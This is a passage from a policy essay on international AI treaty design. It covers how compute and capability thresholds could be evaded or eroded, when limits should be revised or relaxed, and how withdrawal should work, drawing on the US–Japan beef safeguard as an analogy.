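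| More compute at use | Test the model with the largest budget a serious user could afford | Budgets that become affordable later |
| Keeping a model internal | Start the duty during training or at first internal use | A model that nobody declares |
| Moving to a non-party | Bind a party's companies wherever they work, and restrict chip sales to non-parties | A non-party with its own developers and chips |

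Under the family rule, a base model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and then given three further rounds of 2 × 10²⁴ each would count as 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the EU's threshold, even though every run was below it. Scher and colleagues do not say whether successive runs count together. Their draft bans further training of older models above 10²³ operations, so a developer might propose ten runs of 9 × 10²² each. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse the series, but it would be safer to include a rule in the text that counts the runs together.

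Their limit on unmonitored chips is a better defence against splitting a large run among small clusters. By their estimate, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Splitting is therefore very slow unless the clusters work together, and the draft forbids dividing or rotating chips among sites for that purpose. Parties would by default refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties and could also stop them from renting chips remotely. These restrictions give states a reason to join, though a weaker one for a country that could make its own chips.

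The distillation rule could cover far too much. A small company that trains a customer-service model on a few thousand answers from a frontier model should not have all of the frontier model's training compute counted toward its own model's total. Drafters could presume that this compute counts but let the company rebut the presumption with an inexpensive capability test.

Sometimes drafters want parties to avoid crossing the threshold. *The Impact of Japan's Trade Agreements and Safeguard Renegotiation on U.S. Access* (Sabala and Davis, 2023) reports that American beef producers have coordinated to slow shipments to Japan so that they would not trigger a higher tariff. Japanese farmers got some relief from imports without the tariff. Similarly, a developer that keeps a model's weapons skills below a threshold has served the treaty's purpose, though one that keeps only its training compute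 below a threshold may not have.

### The Japanese beef safeguard

Japan cut its tariffs on American beef under a 2019 trade agreement, but it could raise them temporarily once imports in a fiscal year passed a set volume. American exporters were in much the same position as AI developers would be under a capability trigger, because crossing the threshold cost them money and they wanted the threshold raised.

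The threshold for the year ending in March 2021 was 242,000 tonnes, which was below the recent average of American exports, according to Sabala and Davis. Imports reached it on 17 March, and the tariff rose from 25.8 to 38.5 percent for 30 days. Euromeat News' *Japan's limit for American beef was reached this month* reports that the US Meat Export Federation urged Tokyo to raise the threshold and projected that imports would otherwise be likely to trigger the safeguard every year.

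The agreement had prepared for this. According to USTR's *FACT SHEET on Provisions of the U.S.-Japan Trade Agreement*, Japan had promised to consult on a *higher* threshold if the safeguard was ever triggered. The two governments announced a deal in March 2022, after a year of consultations, as Rappler (2022) reported. It took effect in January 2023. USTR's *Protocol Amending the Beef Safeguard Provisions of the U.S.-Japan Trade Agreement* (2022) lists three conditions, all of which must now hold before Japan can raise the tariff:

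1. Imports from the United States exceed the original threshold, which rises over time.
2. Imports from the United States and the original members of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that includes Australia and Canada, together exceed the pact's own threshold.
3. Imports from the United States exceed those of the previous year. This condition lasts only until 2027.

The second condition would have prevented the 2021 tariff increase. Combined imports that year were about 581,000 tonnes, and the pact's threshold was 613,600.

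### Correction or relief

There was a good case for correcting the numbers. Negotiators had calculated the Pacific pact's threshold when they expected the United States to join, then left it unchanged after the United States withdrew. The remaining members used less than 54 percent of it in 2020–21, so Australian exporters had plenty of room while their American competitors hit a separate, much tighter limit. If the safeguard was meant to protect Japanese farmers from too much imported beef, it makes sense to look at total imports.

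But both governments knew these figures when they signed, and the safeguard worked as they had written it. They had to consult only about raising the threshold. American officials said openly in USTR's *United States and Japan Reach an Agreement to Increase Beef Safeguard* (2022) that the change would make higher tariffs less likely. The third condition also has little to do with protecting farmers. If American imports jumped to 300,000 tonnes and then slipped to 295,000, the second year's imports could not trigger the safeguard, however badly farmers were doing.

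The exporters' forecast was wrong in its first year, 2021–22, when American shipments fell to about 222,000 tonnes, below even the old threshold. By 10 March 2026, with three weeks of the fiscal year left, American shipments had reached 66 percent of the American threshold and combined imports had reached 72 percent of the Pacific threshold, according to USDA Japan's *USJTA Safeguard Tracker* (2026).

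On balance, the new combined test was a sound correction, but the governments reached it through a procedure designed to give relief. Sabala and Davis estimated that the new rule would not change American exports in 2028–29 and would raise them by about $5 million in 2033–34. Dropping the 30-day minimum for the higher tariff would have added another $8.5 million. These sums are small, but a similar concession in an AI treaty could allow the release of a dangerous model.

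Japan had made a more convincing correction in 2006. It had banned American beef after a case of mad cow disease, so when trade resumed, a threshold based on the previous year's imports would have been far too low. Japan allowed import levels from before the ban to be used instead. The ban had clearly caused the distortion, and Japan raised the threshold even though its own farmers gained from a low one.

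An AI treaty could apply a new threshold only to models whose training begins after the change. A developer whose model had crossed the old threshold would then gain nothing for that model by renegotiating it. The treaty could also require more than one case before a revision. One term of a US–Japanese side letter on safeguards (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2019) provides for consultations only after a safeguard has applied twice within three years. For AI, the parties might wait to revise a threshold until models from two different developers had crossed it and turned out to be harmless.

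### Who may change the limit

Scher and colleagues would let a technical body adjust compute limits, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Amendments to the main text would need only the Executive Council's consensus. Other parties could recommend changes but not block them, which India or France might find hard to accept. Under *Article XIV* of If Anyone Builds It, an amendment would need either every party to accept it, or the council to recommend it and no one to object within 90 days. A majority of the council could change technical definitions.

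Consensus protects the agreement against short-term pressure to relax it, as Scher and colleagues argue, but it also blocks tightening. A compute limit left unchanged becomes looser as the compute needed for a given capability falls, and they cite an estimate that it falls threefold each year. At that rate, by the first review conference, three years in, a run at their limit of 10²⁴ operations would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. Their restrictions on research are meant to slow this, but nobody knows by how much.

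The head of the technical body could lower the limit in an emergency, but either country could veto the change after thirty days. The country whose developers were closest to the limit would have the strongest reason to veto it.

### When to relax, and how to leave

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks what should allow the parties to raise a compute limit. The paper assumes that NATO members and China have signed and that some weaker AI powers have not. It judges possible conditions by four criteria. An accurate condition holds only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to game it. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether the parties have met it. The other two criteria are how much sovereignty a condition leaves to states, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties. These are five of the seven options:

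| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

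A rating of "medium" may be too high for the accuracy of counting incidents. As Finke points out, a period with few or no incidents while models are restricted is weak evidence of what would happen without restrictions, and somebody who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause an incident.

Progress in safety does best on accuracy, the criterion Finke considers most important, but it is hard to define. In one test the paper describes, people spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the first result had been enough to relax a treaty, the parties would have relaxed it too early.

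Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

This approach reflects how little anyone knows, but it is risky for the agreement to end unless the parties act. A government that wants it to end can reject every proposed condition, and the paper acknowledges that companies could spend the last year preparing to resume. It would be safer for the existing limits to continue until the parties adopted something else. Five years is also a long time to leave a compute limit unchanged. If training efficiency triples each year, a run at the limit after five years would match one that used 243 times as much compute at the start.

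The proposals also disagree about withdrawal. Finke would let a state leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. This is meant to let signatories stay ahead if a non-signatory acquires enough chips to catch up, since the fastest construction of a large data centre so far took about four months. Without such a rival, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

Scher and colleagues' proposal and *Article XV* from If Anyone Builds It both require a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing, and to give up or disable its large chip clusters during that time. This would prevent a state from leaving in order to race. But a great power may not accept this in advance, and it may be difficult to enforce against one that changed its mind.

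With a capability trigger, a state might give notice of withdrawal just after its own model crossed the threshold. If withdrawal took effect four months after notice, the state could escape the last two months of a six-month pause. Any duty that has already begun should therefore continue after withdrawal.

### Updating quickly without giving way

The pressure to raise a threshold is greatest when a company is about to cross it. Barring the company's host state from voting on the change would help in a large council, but in a council of two it would leave the decision to a rival. Fixed review dates would help a little, because a company could not choose when the threshold is reviewed.

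The parties could write a schedule for lowering the compute limit into the original treaty. A limit of 10²⁵ operations that fell threefold each year would reach about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years. If the compute needed for a given capability had fallen only twofold a year, the limit would be about 3.4 times too strict. If it had fallen fivefold a year, the limit would be about 4.6 times too loose. The technical body could correct errors of that size within bounds set by the treaty. The United States and China would probably still insist on a veto over larger changes, but using it would leave the schedule in force, rather than a fixed limit that grew weaker each year.

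Capability thresholds should need less revision. Finke suggests that limits based directly on dangerous abilities might not need relaxation conditions, though nobody can yet specify those abilities in a way developers cannot game. A threshold of 10 percentage points of added success can stay the same while testers replace old tasks and tools.

A new test could still effectively raise the threshold without a formal change. Before adopting one, the technical body should run the old and new tests on the same models. If six models cross the threshold on the old test but only four do on the new one, the body should have to show that the other two were false alarms or adjust the scoring until they cross it again.
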